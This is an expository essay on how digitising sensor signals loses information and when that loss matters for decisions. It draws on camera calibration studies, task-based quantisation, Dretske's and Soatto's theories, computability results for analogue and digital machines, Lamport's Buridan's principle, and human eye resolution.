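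Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call the idea that the Bekenstein bound is a general limit on information "folklore rather than established fact". A version by the physicist Casini has been proved. In the communication model Hayden and Wang studied, the bound holds for ordinary bits and quantum bits, but fails for a more exotic quantum resource called zero-bits unless limits on space and energy apply to the sender as well as the receiver.

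### Rounded constants inside the sensor

Sensors also round stored calibration constants, which are independent of the incoming signal. *Digital Methods to Quantify Sensor Output Uncertainty in Real Time* (Kaparounakis and Stanley-Marbell, 2025) examines a cheap 768-pixel thermal camera. The camera needs 37 calibration parameters to turn a raw reading into a temperature, and the manufacturer stores them as rounded integers to save memory. The researchers took readings of a calibrated heat source with four of these cameras at 21 temperatures. For each reading, they recalculated the temperature 500,000 times, randomly varying the stored constants within their rounding intervals.

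The temperature differed from the camera's normal output by up to 5.35 °C. The range containing 95% of the results was up to 7.16 °C wide, compared with 6 °C for the manufacturer's stated accuracy of ±3 °C. The uncertainty was greatest in the corners of the image and at high temperatures. These figures describe which temperatures are consistent with the stored constants, not errors measured against the heat source. They would be the same with a perfect converter and no noise.

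Dither in the signal cannot remove this error, because every reading uses the same rounded constants, so the error does not average out. A rounded constant also contributed to the failure of a Patriot missile battery in 1991. In one thermal image, the rounding alone led a standard edge-finding program to mark an average of 27 of the 768 pixels as edges where there were none. Keeping only edges that appeared in at least 80% of the recalculations raised precision by an average of 46 percentage points over ten scenes. But sensitivity fell by 17 points, so a system looking for people would have missed more real outlines.

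Using more memory would address the cause of the uncertainty. According to Kaparounakis and Stanley-Marbell, who have a commercial interest in the uncertainty-tracking processors they tested, two extra bits per stored value would reduce the uncertainty by 75% but take 48% more memory. Storing every value in 32 bits would nearly eliminate the uncertainty but take about six and a half times the memory.

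## When does lost information matter for a decision?

Lost information matters for a decision when it could have changed the right action. If a camera stores the same numbers for two scenes and the car should brake in both, the loss does no harm. If the car should brake in one and drive on in the other, no software can choose correctly in both. Since rounding always merges some scenes, it is tempting to argue as follows:

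1. Digitising a continuous signal discards information.
2. Some of the information in a physical signal bears on safety.
3. Therefore digitising discards information that bears on safety, and digital perception is necessarily unsafe.

Rounding discards information, but whether any of that information is task-relevant depends on the decision, the sensor and the scene. Almost any street scene contains task-relevant information, but it does not follow that rounding discards some of it. Similarly, a library that owns some medical books and throws away some books may not have thrown away any medical ones.

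### Scenes that share a record

A rule that uses only the stored numbers can be safe in every scene if and only if each possible record has at least one action that is safe in all the scenes that could produce it. Braking is often such an action, so a cautious car can tolerate losing a good deal of detail. But braking hard on a motorway with a lorry close behind is dangerous if the road ahead is empty, so there the record has to show whether the road is empty.

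Suppose a car must brake when an obstacle is less than 40 metres away. If its sensor rounds distances to the nearest metre, it records obstacles at 39.6 and 40.4 metres as 40, although only the nearer one requires braking. If the sensor instead rounds down to a multiple of 10 metres, it loses more detail but keeps everything the braking decision needs, because it records every distance below 40 metres as 30 or less and every other distance as 40 or more.

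Digitising can lose information that a braking decision needs, because the distance a car needs to stop varies with conditions. A car travelling at 20 m/s that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 39 metres to stop. On a wet road, where it might brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 60. A converter has finitely many levels, so it cannot have a division between levels at every possible stopping distance. However the levels are chosen, there will be some conditions in which a safe distance and an unsafe one give the same reading. With one-metre levels, though, a car that brakes whenever the recorded level includes an unsafe distance brakes at most a metre early.

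### What a decision needs to keep

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that serves a decision as well as the full data would. Soatto (2008), in *Steps Toward a Theory of Visual Information*, defines it through the risk R, the average cost of wrong decisions. If φ(I) is any summary of an image I, then

min R(rules that use I) ≤ min R(rules that use φ(I)),

which is the data-processing inequality restated for decisions. The summary is sufficient if the two sides are equal. The whole image is always sufficient, so the useful one is the minimal sufficient statistic, which can be calculated from any other sufficient statistic and so keeps nothing superfluous. Sufficiency is always relative to a task, because the risk is.

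The coat and the road provide an example. Suppose 16 pixels all view one patch, which is equally likely to be coat, averaging 142 electrons a pixel, or road, averaging 164, and the only noise is the random arrival of photons. Let S be the total number of electrons in the 16 pixels. The logarithm of how many times more probable the readings are if the patch is road than if it is coat comes to

S · ln(164/142) − 16 × (164 − 142) ≈ 0.144 S − 352.

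The 16 readings matter only through their total, S, so S is a sufficient statistic. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to answer "road" when S is above 2,444, and this rule is wrong about once in 5,000 times. A single bit that records whether S is above 2,444 is therefore as useful for this decision as all 16 readings. One bit is also enough for any other two-way decision, because a system can work out the best answer from the full evidence and store only that answer.

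The system loses more information if it rounds the readings before combining them. Suppose each of the 16 pixels first rounds its reading to one bit, above or below 152.7 electrons, and the system then takes a majority vote, settling ties at random. The vote is wrong about once in 370 times, because a reading of 153 electrons counts as much as one of 190. At the earlier rate of 157 one-bit readings for every 100 unrounded ones, the system would need about 25 pixels to match the accuracy it gets from adding up 16 unrounded readings. A 12-bit converter largely avoids this loss because its steps are much finer than the noise.

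One bit, recording which side of a threshold the total falls on, is enough only while the threshold stays fixed. If pedestrians appear in one frame in a thousand, and missing one is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the best threshold rises from 2,444 to 2,460. Totals between those two figures should then be classified as "coat" instead of "road", but they can't be identified from a bit that records only the comparison with 2,444.

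The bit also discards how strong the evidence was. A total of 2,450 makes the readings only about 2.5 times more probable if the patch is road, while a total of 2,600 makes them about six billion times more probable, yet both give the same bit. A second sensor that weakly suggests a pedestrian should overturn the first verdict and not the second. For systems that report probabilities, *ETC* (2026), a paper on compressing images for AI models, gives the cost of such losses. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the true answer Y, then replacing the full input V with a compressed version Z raises the lowest achievable average penalty by

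I(Y; V) − I(Y; Z) = I(Y; V | Z),

which is exactly the information about the answer that the compression discarded. Detail that says nothing about Y costs nothing.

### Rounding with the task in mind

In task-based quantisation, the designer decides what the system has to find out, and the hardware combines the analogue signals accordingly before rounding them. Shlezinger, Eldar and Rodrigues (2018), in *Hardware-Limited Task-Based Quantization*, simulated a receiver that takes 120 noisy measurements of a radio signal to estimate eight numbers that describe the signal's echoes. An analogue stage forms eight weighted sums of the measurements, and eight ordinary converters round the sums. At five bits per converter, or 40 bits in total, the estimates were effectively as accurate as the best ones from unrounded measurements.

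Converting the 120 measurements separately would take at least 120 bits, one for each. An idealised quantiser that rounded all 120 jointly, but was designed to reproduce them instead of the eight numbers, did substantially worse with the same number of bits. In a second simulation, Shlezinger and colleagues estimated four variances from 240 measurements. For most of the bit budgets they tried, rounding the measurements separately gave worse estimates than ignoring the data and guessing the average.

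Computing the best estimates in the analogue stage and rounding them directly is close to the best design, but identical converters share one range, so an estimate that varies little uses only a few of the levels. A better design mixes the estimates before rounding so that each converter receives a signal with the same variance, and software undoes the mixing afterwards.

This design requires a statistical model of how the measurements relate to the unknowns. *Deep Task-Based Quantization* (Shlezinger and Eldar, 2019) replaces the model with a neural network trained on examples. In simulations, the network identified transmitted symbols about as reliably as the best possible rule that has no limit on bits. All of these results concern average error, so they show that a few well-chosen bits usually suffice but do not bound the worst-case error.

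Learned rounding has also worked on recordings of human movement. *γ-Quant* (Fatima, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) used five sets of recordings from people wearing accelerometers, sensors that measure changes in speed. A neural network had to name the wearer's activity from one second of data at a time, and the researchers always tested it on a person it had not been trained on. They compared the original readings with coarser versions that used either equal steps or steps whose widths the system learned along with the task. The learned steps can be finer around the value that gravity produces on each axis, where small movements show up.

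The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the activities, with 100 as a perfect score. For each activity, F1 combines the share of cases the network found with the share of its detections that were right.

| Recordings | Original readings | 4 bits, equal steps | 4 bits, learned steps | 2 bits, learned steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor workouts | 71.0 | 63.7 | 70.2 | 64.0 |
| Laboratory work | 25.6 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 16.9 |
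| Basketball | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| Walking, stairs and similar | 71.2 | 69.8 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| Walking and changes of posture | 54.6 | 52.1 | 52.5 | 41.9 |

With four bits and learned steps, the scores stay within about two points of those from the original readings. Fatima and colleagues also describe the two-bit scores for workouts and laboratory work as comparable to the originals, but these are 7 and 9 points lower. Two bits matched the original readings only in the fourth set, where a single learned curve for all axes scored 71.4. The researchers simulated the coarse converters from data that was already digital, so the comparison cannot show what the original converters lost. Scores for laboratory work were low even with the original readings, so rounding was not the network's main difficulty there.

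None of this shows that four bits would be enough to recognise that a wearer is having a seizure, for example. The learned steps suit the listed activities, and a seizure's distinctive movements might fall in a range where the steps are wide.

### Does recognition require loss?

The American philosopher Fred Dretske argued that recognising something always involves discarding information. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he imagined a speedometer that registers 100 equally likely speeds, from 0 to 99 miles an hour, connected to a device that plays one of four tones, one for each gear. The third tone sounds at any speed from 25 to 49 miles an hour. It carries only 2 bits of information about the speed, while the speedometer carries about 6.6, but the tone classifies the speed and the speedometer does not. Dretske argued in *Sensation and Perception* (1981), a reprinted part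 of the book, that a system that has lost no information has not yet treated different things as the same, so it has not recognised anything.

Dretske used "analogue" and "digital" in an unusual sense. For him, a signal carries the fact that something is an F in digital form if it carries no more specific information about that thing, and in analogue form if it does. The sentence "the cup has coffee in it" carries that fact in digital form, while a photograph carries it in analogue form because it also shows how much coffee there is and how dark it is. By this definition, a file of rounded pixel values represents a pedestrian in analogue form, and the label "pedestrian" that software derives from it is digital.

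Dretske's claim is a good reply to anyone who thinks that losing information is a defect in itself. Even a fully analogue machine would have to ignore differences in height and clothing to respond to pedestrians in the same way. However, his claim is about loss during classification, so it gives no reason to think that discarding information earlier, in the converter, is harmless.

In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), Dretske says that a signal carries the information that something is F only if the probability of its being F, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is 1. If either a pedestrian's coat or the road could have produced a stored value of 6, that value does not carry the information that the road is empty, however rare pedestrians are. Few noisy sensors could meet this standard, and engineers usually settle for a small probability of error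 or a worst-case bound.

One objection to relying on recognition is that it discards information a later task may need. A driver who must stay under 30 miles an hour gets no help from the third tone, which sounds at both 29 and 43. Dretske acknowledged that the device cannot adapt, and contrasted it with a child learning to recognise daffodils. Her eyes already take in everything she needs, and she learns to extract more from it. Such learning answers the objection only if a richer record still exists. A driver who can see the speedometer can start to watch for 30, but one who hears only the tones cannot.

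### Actionable information and unforeseen tasks

Soatto, a computer scientist, tried to define which part of an image matters. He calls anything that changes the image but not the right answer a nuisance, such as the viewpoint or the lighting when the task is to recognise a chair. He defines actionable information as the entropy, or average uncertainty in bits, of the most detailed summary of the image that stays the same however the nuisances vary. For example, if the only nuisance is a change of contrast across the whole image, the direction in which brightness increases at each point stays the same. An image of pure random noise takes the most bits to store but may contain nothing useful for a decision.

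Some nuisances, such as a change of contrast, are reversible, so a system can remove them without losing information. Rounding and occlusion, where one object hides another, cannot be undone from a given image. Soatto argues that a system that can control its sensor may be able to undo them by moving, because going closer reveals finer detail and going around an obstacle reveals what it hid. In his account, this could make the error in a visual decision as small as desired, but only in the limit of unrestricted exploration, which is impossible for a car about to hit someone.

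Soatto's definition faces the same objection as Dretske's claim, because what counts as a nuisance depends on the task. Lighting is a nuisance when the task is to recognise a pedestrian, but when it is to decide whether to slow before a blind corner, a glow on the opposite wall may be the only sign of an approaching car. Soatto himself asks whether a representation means anything when the task is unknown.

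Lost information can matter when a network must recognise inputs unlike its training data. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network which learns an ideally compressed, sufficient representation from one kind of image, such as medical scans, discards the features that mark an image as being of that kind. Every training image has those features, so they do not help to distinguish one disease from another, but the network would need them to detect that an image is not a scan at all. In an experiment, networks trained on medical images were poor at recognising that handwritten digits were not medical images. At a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, they misclassified 53% of the other.

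Real networks compress less than the theorem assumes, and the researchers found a simple remedy. They added a second network, trained on varied images, to check what kind of image each input was. This worked because the original images were still available, so the second network could use features the first had ignored. If the sensor had discarded those features, this check would not have been possible.

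A system must keep more data if it doesn't know its task when it compresses. Suppose one task needs the sum of two pixels, which gives their overall brightness, and another needs their difference, which reveals an edge. Either task needs one number, but a system that doesn't yet know which task it will have must keep two. Katende (2026), in *What Must Survive?*, proves a general version of this for tasks that are weighted sums of the data. In one of his examples, a computer model of a structure has 64 regions, and a later question will concern one of them. The system must keep 384 numbers if it knows the region before compressing, and 8,448 if it doesn't.

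*Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) suggests keeping an original copy of the data in case the tasks change. This is sensible for a data set on a server. In a sensor, the converter's output is usually the most original copy available, so the converter's designer has to allow for tasks that are not yet known.

### Counting pixels on a pedestrian

How much detail a camera keeps of a pedestrian is easy to calculate. A camera that views 60 degrees with 1,920 pixels has 32 pixels per degree on average. A pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and 100 metres away spans 0.29 degrees, or about 9 pixels. A cable one centimetre thick at the same distance spans 0.0057 degrees, or about 0.2 of a pixel. (An ordinary lens spreads its pixels unevenly and gives about 29 per degree in the centre, which reduces the pedestrian to about 8.)

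In 1958, John Johnson of the US Army's research laboratories at Fort Belvoir measured how much detail people need to pick out and identify military targets. Observers viewed scale models of targets through night-vision equipment, and Johnson compared their success with the finest pattern of black and white bars they could make out at the same contrast. To succeed half the time, an observer needed about one pair of bars across the target's narrower dimension to detect that something was there, four to recognise what kind of thing it was and 6.4 to identify the particular model. A pair of bars takes at least two pixels, so these criteria require at least about 2, 8 and 13 pixels.

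Later rules differ because they cover different tasks. A 2014 international standard for security cameras called for 25 pixels per metre for an operator to detect a person and 125 to recognise someone the operator knows. KITTI, a 2012 driving benchmark that researchers still use, scores software only on objects at least 40 pixels tall in its easy category and at least 25 pixels tall in the others. The table applies each figure to the 60-degree camera and a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall.

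| Rule | Requirement | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson, detection | 2 pixels across | 460 m |
| Johnson, recognition | 8 pixels across | 115 m |
| Johnson, identification | 13 pixels across | 72 m |
| Security standard, detection | 25 pixels per metre | 73 m |
| Security standard, recognising a known person | 125 pixels per metre | 15 m |
| KITTI, most categories | 25 pixels tall | 125 m |
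| KITTI, easy category | 40 pixels tall | 78 m |

None of these distances is a safety limit. Johnson's criteria describe a 50% success rate, which is far too low for a braking system. Reaching about 95% takes twice as many bars, which cuts the recognition distance to 57 metres. KITTI's figures show which pedestrians the benchmark counts and don't measure which ones software can find. The US Army eventually replaced Johnson's criteria with a measure that adds up the visible contrast at every scale of detail, because two devices that resolve equally fine bars can differ greatly in how clearly they show larger shapes.

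Pixel counts can also understate how far away a camera can detect an object. By Johnson's criteria, the camera should not detect the cable until it is about 9 metres away, where it spans two pixels. But a black cable that covers 0.18 of a pixel blocks up to 18% of that pixel's light. If the sky behind it supplies 3,000 electrons a pixel, the cable removes about 550, ten times the random variation of 55. At dusk, with 150 electrons a pixel, it removes only 27, about twice the variation, but over 100 pixels along the cable's length the total shortfall is 22 times the variation. Against a plain background, the camera can therefore detect the cable from much farther away than it can resolve it. Against branches, whose brightness varies by more than 18% from pixel to pixel, the camera could easily miss it.

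The camera loses the cable's thickness. A grey cable with twice the thickness and half the contrast against the background dims the pixel equally. So does a spider's thread a tenth of a millimetre thick and a metre from the lens, if it is as dark as the cable and in focus. This loss matters for the decision because a drone should avoid the cable but can ignore the thread. More bits would not help, because the cable and the thread send the same light into the pixel. Moving forward half a metre would help, because the thread would then block twice as much light and the cable would look almost the same.

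## Would analogue hardware or a living eye do better?

Analogue hardware would avoid rounding, but noise, blur and saturation would still make some different scenes indistinguishable. An analogue camera with the same lens and pixels could not distinguish the cable from the spider's thread. Analogue machines still have serious advocates, partly because mathematicians have proved that an idealised one could solve problems that no digital computer can. Human eyes also cope well with dusk and glare without an analogue-to-digital converter.

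### What "analogue" means

In everyday speech, analogue means continuous and digital means discrete. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this distinction precise in *Languages of Art* (1968). On his account, an analogue scheme always has a third symbol between any two, so nobody could establish exactly which symbol a given mark is. A thermometer is analogue if every height of the liquid counts as a different reading, and digital if only the nearest line on the scale counts.

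David Lewis argued in *Analog and Digital* (1971) that some analogue computers work in steps. A machine that represents numbers by electrical resistance is still analogue if its dials click between fixed settings. For Lewis, a representation is analogue if a basic physical magnitude, such as resistance or voltage, stands for the number. Corey Maley took a similar view in *Analog and Digital, Continuous and Discrete* (2011), where an analogue representation grows or shrinks along with the quantity it represents. The sand in an hourglass does this, although it comes in grains. Binary digits don't, since 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000. By Maley's definition, the charge in a pixel is analogue, although it consists of a whole number of electrons.

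John Haugeland, in *Analog and Analog* (1981), instead distinguished digital from analogue schemes by how well people or machines can write and read their symbols. They can do this perfectly with a digital scheme, as when a copyist gets every letter of a sonnet right, but only approximately with an analogue one, as when a painter copies a portrait. On this account, some copying error is part of what makes a scheme analogue.

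None of the four definitions implies that an analogue device keeps all the information in a signal, and Haugeland's suggests that it will lose more as processing continues. Suppose a signal has a million times the power of the noise, so each sample can carry about 10 bits. If the signal then passes through 100 amplifiers, cables and memories that each add as much noise as it started with, the noise power grows about a hundredfold and the limit falls to about 6.6 bits. Rounding the signal once at the start, in steps as wide as the noise's standard deviation, loses less than 0.06 bits per sample, and digital circuits can then copy the result a hundred times without further loss. The data-processing inequality applies to voltages as well as to stored numbers, so no later analogue stage can recover what an earlier one lost.

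### Where analogue circuits help

Analogue circuits are most useful before the converter. Task-based quantisation, which forms the right weighted sums before rounding, needs far fewer bits than rounding every measurement. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes another example, the logarithmic pixel, which imitates the eye's response to brightness. Its voltage rises by the same amount each time the light grows tenfold, so it can still measure a headlight many times too bright for an ordinary pixel.

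Logarithmic pixels also make better use of the converter. If 8 bits cover a brightness range of a million to one, each level is about 5.5% brighter than the one below. The coat and the road, at 142 and 164 electrons, would be two to three levels apart, whereas the ordinary 8-bit pixel stored both as 6. Photon noise would still add random error to each reading.

Analogue computers also save time and energy. For example, an engineer can solve the equation for exponential decay by taking a circuit that integrates a voltage over time and feeding its output back into its input. The voltage then follows the solution without any program. Ulmann and colleagues report an analogue design for a central step in language models that cuts energy use by a factor of up to 10,000 compared with graphics processors, at a quality comparable to GPT-2, a model from 2019. A braking system could use the time saved,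 but these gains don't add information about the scene.

### A problem that no digital computer can solve

The best argument that digital machines are inferior in principle concerns inverse problems, which involve working out a cause from its measured effects. A hospital scanner, for example, measures how a body absorbs or emits radiation from many directions, and software reconstructs the image. The measurements are y = Ax + e, where x is the unknown image, A describes the scanner and e is noise. There are usually fewer measurements than unknowns, so many images fit the measurements. A common method, basis pursuit, chooses an image with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reproduce the measurements to within a tolerance ε. This favours images in which most values are zero.

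Mathematicians use the Turing machine as their standard model of a digital computer. It manipulates symbols one at a time by fixed rules, with unlimited time and memory. A real number such as π has infinitely many digits, so the machine works with approximations as accurate as its program requests. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, proved that no Turing machine can solve all inverse problems of a given size by basis pursuit with a controlled error, when the tolerance is fixed below 1 and there are fewer measurements than unknowns. They also proved a limit on the accuracy that any such algorithm can guarantee. The same limit applies to neural networks that run on digital computers.

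A tiny example shows where the difficulty comes from. Let there be two unknowns and one measurement,

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1,

with a tolerance of 0.1 and with a₁ and a₂ both very close to 1. If a₁ is the larger, the cheapest solution puts everything into x₁, which gives about (0.9, 0). If a₂ is the larger, the answer is about (0, 0.9). If they are equal, any split is correct. Now give a Turing machine two numbers that are both exactly 1, in the form of approximations. It has to answer after a finite number of requests, perhaps when it knows each number to a million decimal places. It would give the same answer if a₁ were larger in some later decimal place, or if a₂ were. The correct values of x₁ in those two cases are 0.9 and 0, so its answer is wrong by at least 0.45 in one of them.

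A Blum–Shub–Smale machine, a model of computation that Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale proposed in 1989, would not have this trouble. It can store any real number exactly, and it can add, multiply or compare two such numbers in a single step, so it would determine at once whether a₁ or a₂ was larger. In *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (2022), Boche, Fono and Kutyniok proved that one such machine can solve every basis pursuit problem of a given size, if all the numbers are real.

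The result has two limits. Many scanners produce complex numbers, which have a size and a phase, and for these the quantity to minimise involves square roots. A Blum–Shub–Smale machine can't compute square roots exactly, though a Turing machine can approximate them as closely as anyone likes. The three authors therefore had to change the quantity, or replace it with an approximation that has no worst-case bound on how far its solutions are from the original ones. They also accept that a Turing machine may still solve a single inverse problem that its designer fixes in advance, because the impossibility applies only to one program that must solve all of them.

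### Exact machines with inexact inputs

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The extended Smale's 9th problem*, and Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, analysed machines that receive approximations of their inputs, whatever hardware they run on. With approximate inputs, the Blum–Shub–Smale machine faces the same barrier as the Turing machine. The argument in the tiny example applies to both because it relies only on the machine having to answer before it can know which number is larger, and not on how the machine calculates. Colbrook and colleagues found that for every accuracy of 10⁻ᵏ with k above 2, there are classes of problems on which no algorithm can reach that accuracy, even though the problems are well-conditioned, meaning that they don't magnify small errors unduly.

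Boche, Fono and Kutyniok reply that this objection ignores the main strength of the Blum–Shub–Smale machine. If the machine receives only rational approximations, it behaves much like a Turing machine, so it unsurprisingly fails where a Turing machine fails. They wanted to know what the machine itself can do, and with exact inputs it can do strictly more than a Turing machine.

This is a good answer to a question about computing models, but it does not help a camera or a scanner, because in perception the inexactness arises before the computer receives anything. A pixel with 150 electrons measures brightness to within about 8%, and storing that reading to infinitely many decimal places would not reduce the error. The paper also calls the Blum–Shub–Smale machine idealised and notes that the effect of noise inside the computation still has to be worked out.

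Ulmann and colleagues, six of whom work for a company that builds analogue computers, go further. They call the extra power of exact-number machines an artefact of unlimited precision and noise-free constants. They say that if the answers must withstand arbitrarily small disturbances, these machines are only as powerful as a Turing machine. They also report a theorem that the usual mathematical model of a real analogue computer can compute the same real functions as a Turing machine. The theorem applies to any bounded range of inputs that includes its end points, and it allows both machines to take longer to give a more accurate answer.

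Precision also costs the same number of bits on either kind of hardware. If a problem magnifies relative errors by a factor κ, then p reliable bits of output require internal accuracy of about

p + log₂ κ bits.

For 8 reliable bits and κ = 1,000, this comes to 18 bits, or about four parts in a million. Digital hardware reaches that by storing longer numbers. An analogue circuit would need equally precise components and calibration, and correspondingly low noise.

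### Borderline cases and unknown bandwidths

The same difficulty affects classification. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) proves that if two classes of continuous input come arbitrarily close to each other, no Turing machine can sort every input correctly. For example, the car that must brake for obstacles less than 40 metres away can never rule out that an obstacle at exactly 40 metres is slightly closer, however accurately it measures the distance. The paper also proves that in such cases no algorithm can flag all of its own errors, so a car could not reliably hand over to a person exactly when it was about to misjudge.

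Rounding removes this difficulty, in a sense. There are finitely many bounded, quantised inputs, so a program could in principle look each one up in a table. The table would be impractically long, since even an 8-bit picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions. But Boche and colleagues add that no algorithm can check, in general, whether the answer for the rounded input agrees with the answer for the original.

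A safety margin is a more practical remedy. If the car may either brake or drive on when an obstacle is between 40 and 41 metres away, a program can measure the distance to within 0.4 metres and brake if the result is below 40.5. The program always finishes, always brakes for obstacles nearer than 40 metres, and never brakes for those beyond 41.

To choose a sampling rate using the sampling theorem, an engineer needs to know the signal's bandwidth. *Optimal Sampling Rate and Bandwidth of Bandlimited Signals* (Boche and Mönich, 2020) proved that some signals have a bandwidth that no program can compute with controlled error, even though programs can compute the signals themselves. *On the Arithmetic Complexity of the Bandwidth of Bandlimited Signals* (Boche, Böck and Mönich, 2022) extended this to the broadest class of band-limited signals. If an engineer knows only that the bandwidth is at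 most some limit, no program that works for the whole class can give a better upper bound than that limit, or a better lower bound than zero.

The reason is that the bandwidth depends on how the infinite sequence of the signal's rates of change at one moment (its speed, its acceleration and so on) behaves in the long run. Altering any finite number of these rates doesn't change the bandwidth, so a program can't establish anything certain about it from a finite number of them. For some narrower classes of signal, a program can compute lower bounds that approach the true bandwidth, but avoiding aliasing requires an upper bound.

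Analogue hardware solves this problem by filtering rather than computing. An anti-aliasing filter limits the signal's bandwidth, and the engineer can measure the filter. Once the bandwidth is limited, digital reconstruction works well. Boche and Mönich show in *Turing Meets Shannon* that for a wide range of band-limited signals, including those with finite energy, a program that can compute the samples with controlled error can also compute the signal between them with controlled error.

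### Buridan's principle

The car with a safety margin still had to turn a continuous distance into a number before comparing it. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport argued in *Buridan's Principle* (1984) that no mechanism can be certain to make a discrete decision about a continuous input, such as this one, within a fixed time. The name comes from the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan and the story of an ass that starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

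Lamport's argument assumes only that the state of a physical system at any later time depends continuously on its starting state. Suppose one bale is at position 0 and the other at position 1, and A_t(x) is the position, after t seconds, of an ass that started at x. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 must take every value in between. So for any t, even one long enough for the ass to starve, there is a range of starting points from which it has reached neither bale.

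The same reasoning applies to a driver at a railway crossing without a barrier, who stops at the line, looks, and crosses if there is time. Suppose the train arrives at time 0 and the car reaches the line at time x. If x is early enough, the car is across the track by time 0. If x is later than 0, the car is still on the near side. If the car's position at time 0 depends continuously on x, some value of x in between puts the car in the middle of the track, and because the track has width, a range of values around it also leaves the car on the track. In practice the driver would start to cross, hesitate, brake and perhaps accelerate again.

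Telling the driver to stop if unsure, as most people suggest, doesn't solve the problem, because deciding whether he is unsure is another discrete decision about a continuous input. The argument doesn't depend on how the driver decides, so it applies to any decision rule. A fixed policy of always waiting would avoid the problem because it leaves nothing to decide, but it would keep drivers waiting at a crossing even when the train is an hour away.

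Lamport accepts that noise can stop anyone from starving the ass on purpose, just as tiny vibrations stop anyone from balancing a ball on a knife edge. Noise doesn't stop the ass from starving by accident, because a vibration is as likely to hold up a ball that lands near the edge at random as to knock it off. Quantum physics is harder to rule out as a solution, since some quantum measurements give only discrete results. Lamport analysed one device that seems to exploit this, and found that a particle could pass between its two detectors and leave no result. He admits that he has no general proof.

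The argument also doesn't show how often indecision happens. Lamport calls it an open question whether indecision has ever caused a real crossing accident, and the chance in any one case may be tiny.

### Converters that cannot decide

In electronics the chance is large enough to measure. A circuit that makes a yes-or-no decision about a continuous voltage typically amplifies the difference between that voltage and a threshold until it is unmistakable. If the difference starts at v₀ and grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in every interval τ, it reaches a full-size signal V after a time of

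t = τ ln(V/v₀).

The time the circuit takes to decide has no upper limit, because v₀ can be as close to zero as you like. But if v₀ is equally likely to take any value up to V, the chance that the circuit is still undecided after time t is e^(−t/τ), which falls exponentially with t.

If a converter with a τ of 20 trillionths of a second makes a billion decisions a second and allows 200 trillionths for each, about one in 22,000 will be unfinished, or 45,000 every second. If it allows the full billionth of a second, one will be unfinished about every 160,000 years. Lamport reports that modern computers deal with the problem, which designers had long overlooked, by allowing more time for each decision. He suspects that some early systems failed once or twice a week because of it. Deliberate tests have also made a circuit that normally decides within a microsecond hang for milliseconds.

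A converter that hasn't settled on 0 or 1 can do more harm than a rounding error, because the half-step limit on rounding error assumes that it has settled. The circuit passes on a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which some parts of the computer may treat as 0 and others as 1. In the common camera design, a counter runs until a rising reference voltage crosses the pixel's, which may happen just as the counter moves from 127 to 128. All eight binary digits change at that step, so a circuit that catches some old digits and some new ones could store any number from 0 to 255. Designers can avoid this with Gray code, a counting sequence in which neighbouring numbers differ in only one digit, so an unsettled digit shifts the result by at most one level.

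Analogue machines have the same problem. The principle applies to any continuous mechanism that must make a discrete decision, including an analogue computer that must either brake or not brake, so discrete data are not the cause. Inside a digital computer, voltages fall into two well-separated ranges, and circuits read them only once they have settled, so hard cases arise mainly where signals come in from outside. Digitising concentrates the problem in a few circuits, where engineers can allow more time for a decision.

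A machine can also be built so that indecision is harmless. Lamport's example is a car heading for a tree in the middle of the road. If the driver must choose left or right without slowing, the car will hit the tree on some approaches. If the driver slows more the closer the car is to a head-on course, and stops if necessary, the car never hits the tree, although it might in theory stand in front of it for a long time. This method does not work for a car that has already started across the railway crossing.

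### How a living eye records a scene

The eye loses information in nearly all the ways a camera does. Light falls on separate receptors, so the eye samples the image. In *Human Photoreceptor Topography*, Curcio, Sloan and colleagues (1990) counted the receptors in donated human retinas and found an average of 4.6 million cones, which work in good light, and 92 million rods, which work in dim light. At the centre of gaze there were about 199,000 cones per square millimetre, or roughly 130 cones across one degree of the visual field. Each cone also merges colours as a photodiode does, because its response depends on how much light it absorbs and not on the wavelength of that light. People distinguish colours by comparing the responses of three types of cone, so many different mixtures of light look identical.

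Display makers have long assumed that people can see about 60 pixels per degree, a figure from the standard eye chart. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, moved a screen towards and away from volunteers and asked when they could still make out fine patterns. The average limit at the centre of gaze was 94 pixels per degree for black and white, 89 for red and green, and 53 for yellow and violet.

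At the eye's 94 pixels per degree, the pedestrian who covered 9 pixels of the 60-degree camera's image at 100 metres would cover about 27. But the eye is this sharp only near the centre of gaze, and a camera with about 5,600 pixels in each row could match that sharpness across all 60 degrees.

The eye's optics blur the image enough to act as an anti-aliasing filter. David Williams showed this in *Aliasing in Human Foveal Vision* (1985) by using laser light to form stripes directly on the retina, which bypassed the blur. When the stripes were too fine for the cones to resolve, observers saw coarse false patterns like those a camera without a filter records.

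Like a camera, the eye can detect things it cannot resolve. Hecht and Mintz found in 1939 that people could see a dark line against a bright background when it was only about half a second of arc wide, a small fraction of the width of a cone cell in the retina. In ideal conditions, that would make the one-centimetre cable visible from about four kilometres.

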